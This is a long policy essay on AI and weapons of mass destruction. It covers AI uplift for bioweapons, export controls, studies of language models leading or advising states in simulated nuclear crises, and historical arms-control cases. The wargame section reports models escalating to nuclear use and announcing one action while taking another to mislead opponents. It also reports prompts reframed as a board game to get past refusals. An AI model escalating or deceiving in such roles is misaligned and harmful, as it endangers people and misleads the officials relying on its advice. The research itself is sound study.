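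Even if AI helps a lot at some stages, the total chance of success can remain low. Suppose a project has five stages, and an untrained person has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If AI raises the chance to 60% at two of the stages, the total becomes 0.29%, which is nine times higher but still very small for any one person. If 1,000 people tried, though, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.3 to nearly three. The number of people willing to try therefore matters more than whether AI removes the barrier, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

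On present evidence, the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing laboratory work still stops most untrained people from making these weapons, but AI has made the relevant information easier to find and understand. AI probably helps people with a few years of training more, because they can judge whether its answers are right and have the skill to act on them.

### Small groups and state programmes

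The danger from small groups comes mostly from weapons that already exist, which corresponds to Anthropic's first threshold. Islamic State, for example, repeatedly used chemical weapons against civilians after 2014 and reportedly tried to get biological ones. A group like this once needed a state to supply expertise, and European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* raises the possibility that AI could supply it instead. AI would replace only part of a state's help, however, because a language model cannot supply a laboratory or restricted materials.

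A state already has laboratories, scientists and suppliers, so it gains little from a chatbot's explanation of textbook methods. It could gain more from design tools or a model near the second threshold, because these might speed up work on agents that existing vaccines, treatments or detectors do not cover. Public evidence on this is scarce because governments tend to classify what they know about other states' use of AI.

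According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other governments mostly have to deter a state programme, because a state can train its own model without filters and make its own DNA. Treaties add some restraint, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale.

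### The proposal to extend the Australia Group

In 2023 the Lowy Institute's *Managing risk* proposed dealing with the problem through the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export rules on the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The article's main precedent was a Canadian-led project that had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 from commercially available material. The article predicted that a person with less than a doctorate could soon do something similar for little more than $20,000 with the help of a language model. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that this prediction was premature for novices, but Anthropic's 2026 judgements are closer to it.

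In November 2023 the same researchers wrote in The Strategist that the group should add language models and other AI tools to the items it covers. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (The Strategist, 2025) renewed the call for the group to prioritize AI and urged Australia to adopt binding rules at home first.

Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had used Western chemicals and equipment to make the chemical weapons it fired at Iran. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how the group works today. Its 42 member states and the European Union maintain five common lists, covering chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. Members add items by consensus, and each then writes them into its own export law. They tell each other which export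 licences they refuse and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. "Catch-all" rules cover unlisted goods if there is reason to suspect they are intended for weapons.

AI would fit this export-control system fairly well, because the lists already cover some software and technical knowledge, including transfers by email or download. A government could require a licence before a company gives foreign customers an unfiltered model above Anthropic's first threshold, or a design tool with high potential for misuse. The US has already used export law to restrict models on a company's own servers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

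On the same day, the group ended its annual meeting in Paris. Members discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026), but their statement includes no new control on AI. The group meets at most twice a year and decides by consensus, whereas Anthropic released two more versions of Mythos between June and November. A control list also needs a clear test for what belongs on it. Chemicals can be identified by their formulas, but a model's danger depends on what it can do for a particular user, which even Anthropic finds hard to judge. Members could list a capability threshold and let a shared team of testers apply it, which would be faster than negotiating over each model.

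The group's membership is a bigger problem than its pace. China is not a member and has sponsored United Nations resolutions that criticise export clubs like it. Russia is not a member either, and the group's members accuse it of using chemical agents against Ukraine. A country can announce that it follows the group's rules without joining or asking permission, as Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. China could do the same for AI models, but it would be following rules written without it by governments that restrict its access to chips.

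### Why rivals might cooperate, and what downloadable models change

The United States and China have a stronger common interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make pathogens than in limiting most military AI. An epidemic that a small group starts in one country can spread to the other. A better drone gives one country an advantage over its rival, but neither government gains military strength from a terrorist's ability to make a pathogen, and a rule against helping terrorists do so would not weaken either army.

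Each government still needs the other to act, because an attacker can use whichever model lacks safeguards. Suppose a government loses 1 point by adopting safeguards, through lost sales and refusals to honest scientists, and each government gains 3 points only if both adopt them. If both do, each ends with 2. A government that acts alone ends with −1, and one that does nothing ends with 0. If a government believes the other will act with probability *p*, its expected gain from adopting safeguards is 3*p* − 1, so it should adopt them when *p* is above one third. A government gains nothing by holding out while the other acts, so this is a trust dilemma, and a summit or a visible first step could help.

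Joint action becomes less likely as more countries learn to build capable models. If 12 governments must all act, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that the other 11 will all join any one of them is only 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

Even if governments cooperated fully, they could not recall a model once its developer had published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Export licences do little to control such a model, because copies are already widespread and governments usually exempt published information from export rules. Developers can leave data on pathogens out of the training material, but researchers have not thoroughly tested how well this works, and a skilled user may be able to put the knowledge back. An international scheme would therefore have to examine models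 before their release, and countries whose companies compete by giving models away would have the most to lose from the delay.

Limits on the strongest hosted models are still useful even if downloadable models reach the same level a year later, because governments can use that year to work on vaccines and disease surveillance and to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. Screening works whichever model the buyer has used, and it leaves open models available for medical research. The United States and China could require their own suppliers to screen orders without agreeing on anything else about AI, and an inspector could check a supplier by placing a test order.

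## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nine states already have nuclear weapons, so AI matters here mainly for how it might affect a leader's decision to use them. Researchers cannot test that in a real crisis, so they have language models lead or advise governments in simulated ones. The models have often threatened nuclear attack in these exercises, and under some rules they have almost always carried one out.

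### Models that run countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and could take up to three a day besides sending messages. Another model then described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios, which started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

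No model reduced tensions over the two weeks, and every model built up its armed forces, even when the game began in peace. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, or 0.21% of the nearly 600 actions the eight nations took. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, launched about 20 strikes per game and justified one of them with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

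Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking each nation to write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the share of games with nuclear strikes fell from about six in ten to none. Making the model's word choice less random cut the score by 48%.

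Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that an operator who wants a calmer model can get one. An operator could probably reverse the same methods to get a bolder model. The score also measured only the nations' aggression, so a nation that gave up everything it valued would have scored very well.

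### Models compared with experts

Unlike those two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included people. It compared three OpenAI models with 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams. In the game, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players advise the president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Before the second round, a new AI weapon misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews. Each model simulated 80 games per version of the instructions.

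GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, so the newer models were not simply more aggressive.

Changes to the prompt had odd effects. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the prompt included the president's instructions, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' behavior. Planners would want to use a model to simulate a particular foreign leader, among other things, but a model that doesn't respond to such descriptions does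 this poorly.

### Nuclear powers against each other

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games. The models led two invented superpowers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They chose actions from a 30-step ladder that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved simultaneously. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

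In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the step at which a state uses a battlefield nuclear weapon. Some higher steps are threats against cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be slightly lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only once because a model, Gemini, chose it. No model took any of the eight steps, out of 30, that involved giving ground. Nuclear use made an opponent back down in only four of 28 cases.

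The last three turns of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini show how this happened. Each model had read that its opponent meant to overthrow its government, that its own leaders faced prison or execution, and that "all options must be considered". The game would end after turn 20, and the side with more territory would win.

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move battlefield nuclear weapons forward | The same |
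| 18 | Threaten Gemini's forces with nuclear attack | A full-scale conventional assault |
| 19 | Several battlefield nuclear strikes | Chose the same, but an accident turned it into an attack on the capital and cities |

By the end of turn 18, GPT-5.2's threats had gone further than its actions. Gemini concluded from this that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted that it would make an all-out conventional effort on turn 19. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and reasoned that it had to improve its position before the final turn. It chose low-yield nuclear strikes on military targets and described the plan as "controlled". Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so Gemini got no warning.

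The accident came from a rule that gave any action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder. This action moved three steps, past a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, to the destruction of the cities, which ended the game. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. The models could have told their opponents that an escalation was unintended, and the prompts suggested it, but none did. They also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

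Payne's rules rewarded such an attack. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A model could therefore destroy its opponent's cities and win without suffering retaliation, an outcome that second-strike forces exist to prevent. The high rate of nuclear use reflects these rules in large part, so it is weaker evidence of what the same models would advise if they expected retaliation.

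### How the set-up changes the result

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne's deadline scenarios also used more frightening language, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler game, where each player either attacks or waits and any attack ends the game. When the players knew which round was the last, every game ended in conflict. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so each side expects an attack and has a reason to strike one round earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, giving each side a reason to attack at the start. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

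*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment, used single questions instead of games. It asked eight American and Chinese models about 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, conventional threats, conventional force, nuclear threats or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

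The country being advised made the largest difference. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States in the same situations. This is not necessarily a fault, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The developer's nationality explains little, since the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options often and another Chinese model, ERNIE, chose them least often.

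Models were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its own side was already winning, it did so in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither.

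Touchent then added an instruction about reasoning language to the winning scenario. Telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, an effect few officers would expect. Telling it to reason in Japanese, with the prompt still in English, gave a rate of 37%. However, five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

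GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups while keeping the model the same.

| Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, single questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, games without a deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, no retaliation possible, in English | 90 of 90 runs |

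Part of the spread arises because one rate is measured per answer and another per game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 33% of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰). That is enough to explain nuclear use in one game in six, but not in eight out of eight. The deadline games lasted only 11 turns on average, which lowers the expected share to 20%. The situation and the rules must account for most of the difference.

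### From games to real decisions

Models may behave differently when they think an exercise is fictional. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The same model might refuse in a real headquarters. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the world was simulated, and some of them still attacked, but the models may have inferred it from country names like Red and Purple.

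Many of the prompts also push towards war. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario which stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was always the winning move. A model that chooses war under such prompts may be doing what the designer asked.

The evidence comparing models with people is also weak. Only Lamparth and colleagues gave both the same task, and their study had no nuclear options and used models that are now long out of date. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, so their record looks far better than that of Payne's models. But as Payne points out, that record covers only 80 years and a few serious crises, and people who play wargames know that nobody will die.

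These experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often a current model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They better support the claim that its advice can depend on details the user may not notice, such as a deadline, the language used or which of five responses to the same prompt the user sees.

No state says that it would let a model decide to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly said the same in 2024. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in 2026 that governments disavow launches by AI fairly easily but have not formally renounced them. Governments may want to keep the option because it could make their threats more credible. Payne cites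 experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because people have less chance to back out.

### Early warning and time to decide

AI can affect nuclear decisions long before anyone gives it authority to make them. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command systems, and that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement.

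Faster early-warning software could give leaders more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than 15. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars pick up the warheads later, and officers assess both before a leader decides. If software cuts the assessment from five minutes to one, the leader gains four minutes. Kimball's worry applies more to the surrounding conventional war. If AI lets an enemy hit hundreds of targets in a day, a government has less time to judge whether the strikes are the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

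Extra minutes help only if the warning is right. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99.9% of alarms are false. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, about half of alarms are right. If a second sensor of the same quality, which fails independently, also gives the alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to 99.9%. A single AI model that merges data from both sensors could remove this protection, because one mistake might make the sensors appear to agree.

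In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A model trained on decades of satellite records might recognise such reflections. But it could not learn from real nuclear attacks, because no missile-warning system has ever recorded one, and test launches and simulations may not include the next unusual case. AI would be safest as an additional check that can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise one by itself.

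### Advice that leaders come to rely on

A leader would probably see a language model's output in a staff paper that summarises the situation and lists options. Kimball warns that such lists may leave out creative solutions, and that leaders under stress may trust the machine over their own judgement. Jensen and colleagues' work gives the first warning some support. They repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. When the only options were cooperation or refusal, GLM and Gemini had refused about 70% of the time. Leaving out conditional cooperation probably made some models look more hostile to arms control than they were.

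The case for taking advice from a model is that it can read more reports than a staff can, and that officers can correct for its faults. They can ask the same question many times, change the order of the options and show the leader how far the answers disagree. Leaders also have human advisers. Whether officers would do all this in a crisis depends on their training, and Perry World House argues more generally that AI's military effects depend more on organisations than on the abilities of any one model. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and many heads of government are probably in that group.

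Models could also influence leaders years before a crisis, through wargames. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, write that AI can reduce the number of analysts a wargame needs and help find new strategies. If officers practised against models like Payne's, which never made a concession, they might learn to expect the same of a real enemy.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

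A government that is sure its nuclear forces would survive an attack can wait to find out whether a doubtful warning is real. Most nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines or trucks for this reason, but better detection could remove that assurance.

Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. AI can help pick out a faint, regular sound from the noise of waves, ships and whales, and can steer uncrewed vessels that carry underwater microphones. Suppose a sensor can hear a submarine 10 km away, and the submarine may be anywhere in 10 million km² of ocean, roughly the area of Europe. Covering that area would take about 32,000 sensors. If AI doubled each sensor's range, about 8,000 would be enough.

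Doubling the range is hard because the software may have to detect a sound only a quarter as strong, and the quietest submarines are already hard to distinguish from the noise of the sea. The other side can make its submarines quieter or send out decoys that imitate them. It would also probably notice thousands of sensors in its patrol areas.

An attacker has to find all the submarines at about the same time. If it has a 90% chance of finding each of eight submarines, and the chances are independent, its chance of finding all eight is only 43% (0.9⁸). A single American submarine that escapes can fire 20 missiles, each with several warheads. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so the same attacker would have a 90% chance of finding it. AI would therefore threaten small fleets long before it threatened the American one.

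Mobile missiles are easier to see but hard to track. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any launchers. Satellites now pass overhead much more often, some have radar that works through cloud and at night, and image-recognition models can search the images far faster than analysts can.

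Launchers are rare among trucks, so even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, as it can with rare attacks in early warning. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy trucks. A model that recognises 99% of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the trucks would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks, and an attacker would need about 1,100 warheads to hit each of them once. Repeated pictures can remove many of the mistakes, for example by showing which vehicles return to a missile base. But a launcher driving at 40 km/h can be 20 km away half an hour after the last picture. The country can also use tunnels, nets and dummy launchers, and RAND's analysts expect AI to help with hiding launchers as well as finding them. An attacker would have to track nearly every launcher continuously, and no state has shown publicly that it can.

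On this evidence, large submarine fleets look safe for some years, while small forces of mobile missiles look the most exposed. Governments may react before the technology works because they do not know what a rival's classified software can find. A government that fears for its missiles may keep them on higher alert, build more, or put several warheads on each. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

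An attack on nuclear forces could also happen by mistake in a conventional war. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Officers can ask the targeting software Maven for missile batteries, and such software might include DF-26 launchers in its list. Kimball writes that India struck nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, although India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. The United States and China could each decide to keep launchers like the DF-26's off software-generated target lists, but neither could tell from outside whether the other had.

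## Earlier attempts to limit new weapons: four cases

Governments worried that their land-based missiles were vulnerable long before anyone could use AI to search for them. In the 1970s the threat came from putting several separately targeted warheads on one missile, a practice the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit in their first agreements on nuclear forces. In 1972 they limited missile defences and joined many other states in banning biological weapons. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people. If early choices shape arsenals, what the parties built after each decision should differ from what they would have built otherwise.

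### Missiles with several warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. It had capped its land-based missiles at 1,054, and extra warheads were a cheap way to gain firepower and to overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

Planners usually assign two warheads to each enemy silo. If one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo, two have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²). At two warheads per silo, 100 single-warhead missiles threaten 50 silos, and 100 ten-warhead missiles threaten 500.

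Suppose each side has 100 missiles. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires them all destroys about 50 of the other side's missiles and has none left, while the other side still has 50. If each missile has ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each of the 100 silos using 20 missiles and keep 80. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and knows that the other does too. McGeorge Bundy, the former US national security adviser, called such a multiple-warhead missile a "good killer, but not a good survivor" (quoted in Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

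Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, argued for a ban on MIRVs in 1969. He warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began that November. In April 1970 the United States offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment, but only with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first test, while the Soviet offer would have let it catch up. The first American MIRVs entered service that June.

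Each side blamed the other. Moscow's counterproposals amounted to a rejection, according to the American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972). The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that Washington had asked for inspections because it knew Moscow would refuse them. He also remembered Kissinger joking that the Soviets were smart to propose banning something that only the Americans had. In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon sides mostly with Dobrynin and adds that the Americans also wanted the Soviet Union to dismantle early-warning radars. Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

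Inspections were probably less necessary than Washington claimed. Satellites cannot detect how many warheads are inside a missile, but radar can track a test flight. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them.

The first SALT agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, capped missiles but not warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that America's 1,710 missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the larger Soviet force. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and, by Kieninger's account, added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The largest of these, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. At two warheads per silo, 308 SS-18s with single warheads would have threatened 154 silos, but with ten each they could threaten 1,540, more than the United States had.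 In 1990 each country had about 10,000 strategic warheads.

At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, Kissinger said of the decisions of 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later he told the Senate that "we would both be better off" if the two countries could have avoided developing MIRVs.

However, Kissinger knew about the coming danger to American silos, which he had described in a memo to Nixon in July 1970. He wanted MIRVs to offset the Soviet build-up. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that Soviet land-based missiles increased from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks. The American MIRV decision clearly affected what both countries built, but Nixon may not have been able to choose a ban, because the Pentagon wanted the weapon badly and the talks opened only seven months before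 it entered service.

### Missile defences, 1972 to 2002

At the same summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. According to *SALT II*, a Pentagon history by the OSD Historical Office, the treaty allowed each country two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country.

The treaty's supporters reasoned that a country whose rival can shoot down some of its missiles will build more missiles. Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. He was wrong about this, at least for the next 15 years. The treaty removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs, but both countries kept deploying them.

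The limits on defences held for 30 years. The United States opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and neither country built a nationwide defence. Such a defence needs huge radars, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down.

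President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the danger of missiles from states the treaty did not bind, such as North Korea and Iran. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never entered into force. START II would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles, but Russia kept its own.

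By 2017 the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors, in Alaska and California. The treaty had allowed 100 at a single site, although it forbade using them to defend the whole country. Cost and technical difficulty, as well as the treaty, had evidently been limiting missile defence. American and Russian strategic arsenals also kept shrinking for more than a decade after the withdrawal.

The slower effects suggest the opposite. In 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, as Russia's answer to American missile defences. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, but such weapons take many years to develop, so a delayed response is plausible. In 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defensive system, now called Golden Dome, which the treaty would have prohibited.

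### A biological weapons ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they did not agree to any inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979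 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

The convention therefore had little effect on either superpower's arsenal at first, since the United States would have disarmed anyway and the Soviet Union armed despite it. American restraint may even have made the Soviet programme look more valuable, because a secret weapon is most useful when the rival has none. The two countries faced a prisoner's dilemma, which a promise alone does not resolve.

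States tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Part of the reason, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), is that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building that houses it may hold commercial secrets. Governments also disagreed about export controls and about protecting their own research on defences against germs.

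Negotiators often agree on the part of a problem they can check and leave out the rest. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, and the two countries went on to conduct well over 1,000 of them.

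Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They also counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Some of their classifications are doubtful. For example, they list SALT among the independently inspected agreements, although each side monitored the other's compliance with its own satellites.

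### Blinding lasers

By 1995 lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were almost ready for armies to buy. A Chinese state company was advertising one, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. The US Army had ordered a rifle-mounted laser that was officially for use against enemy optical sights but was strong enough to destroy a person's eyesight. The Pentagon at first opposed a ban, then changed its policy. The army cancelled the weapon in October 1995, the same month that states adopted the ban in Vienna.

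The ban on blinding lasers is short and narrow. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but allows dazzlers, which blind them temporarily, and powerful lasers that destroy equipment, such as the one Ukraine has used to shoot down a drone. China, Russia and the United States have all joined, though the United States did so only in 2009. No army is known to have used banned lasers on a large scale, even though modern industry could easily make them.

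This case comes closest of the four to what advocates of early limits on AI want. Governments banned the weapon before it had spread, and it did not spread afterwards. But they gave up little, because they could still stop a soldier from aiming by blinding him for a minute with a dazzler. Engineers had also already built working devices, so delegates knew exactly what they were prohibiting.

### Whether states ban only what they do not want

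The main objection to learning from such bans is that governments choose what to ban. Suppose they consider 20 new weapons, want ten of them and ban the other ten. Every ban will appear to succeed, although none changed what anybody built. A historian could then use the record to learn which weapons armies found useful, but not how much agreements can achieve.

MIRVs, the American half of the biological weapons case and the recent history of landmines all fit this objection well. After 1997 more than 160 states joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland kept to the treaty while they did not expect to need mines, but left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they now wanted them on their borders with Russia and Belarus.

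Of the four cases, missile defences best answer the objection. The Soviet Union had already built a system, and Nixon planned one with as many as a dozen sites. In 1969 the US Senate let that plan go ahead by a single vote. Krepon describes the Pentagon as lukewarm about missile defence, but the government was divided. The treaty settled the matter for three decades, even though President Reagan spent heavily on research during that time and wanted to deploy a far larger system. An agreement can make a large difference when the decision would otherwise have been close.

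The case of blinding lasers partly answers the objection. Some officers wanted the lasers enough to place an order, but the campaign for a ban changed the Pentagon's mind. Poison gas, which is not one of the four cases, is similar. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that gas still has military value because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing. Yet most states have given it up, partly because they fear that an enemy would use gas in return.

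The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* that rivals cannot agree on meaningful limits at all, because the hostility that makes limits desirable also makes them politically impossible. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply his argument to AI in a passage they say an AI model largely wrote. They expect China to break any agreement while American companies obey it. The Soviet germ programme is a precedent for this fear. But the ABM Treaty is a counterexample to Gray's claim, because it bound two hostile states for most of the Cold War's last two decades. Unlike in the germ programme case, each state could see the other's radars.

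### The conditions for success

Lamberth and Scharre wrote both the CNAS paper and the later article on arms control for AI. They draw on cases ranging from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties, and conclude that limits work when states want them and can carry them out.

Whether states want to limit a weapon depends mostly on its military value, which they weigh against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, endangers civilians or makes war more likely.

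Whether they can carry it out depends on four things:

- The rule must be clear. "No gas" is easier to keep than a list of permitted uses.
- Armies must be able to obey it in war. Between the world wars, states agreed that submarines should warn merchant ships before sinking them, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot.
- Each side must be able to see whether the others comply, through inspectors or by its own means.
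- The fewer states that have to agree, the better.

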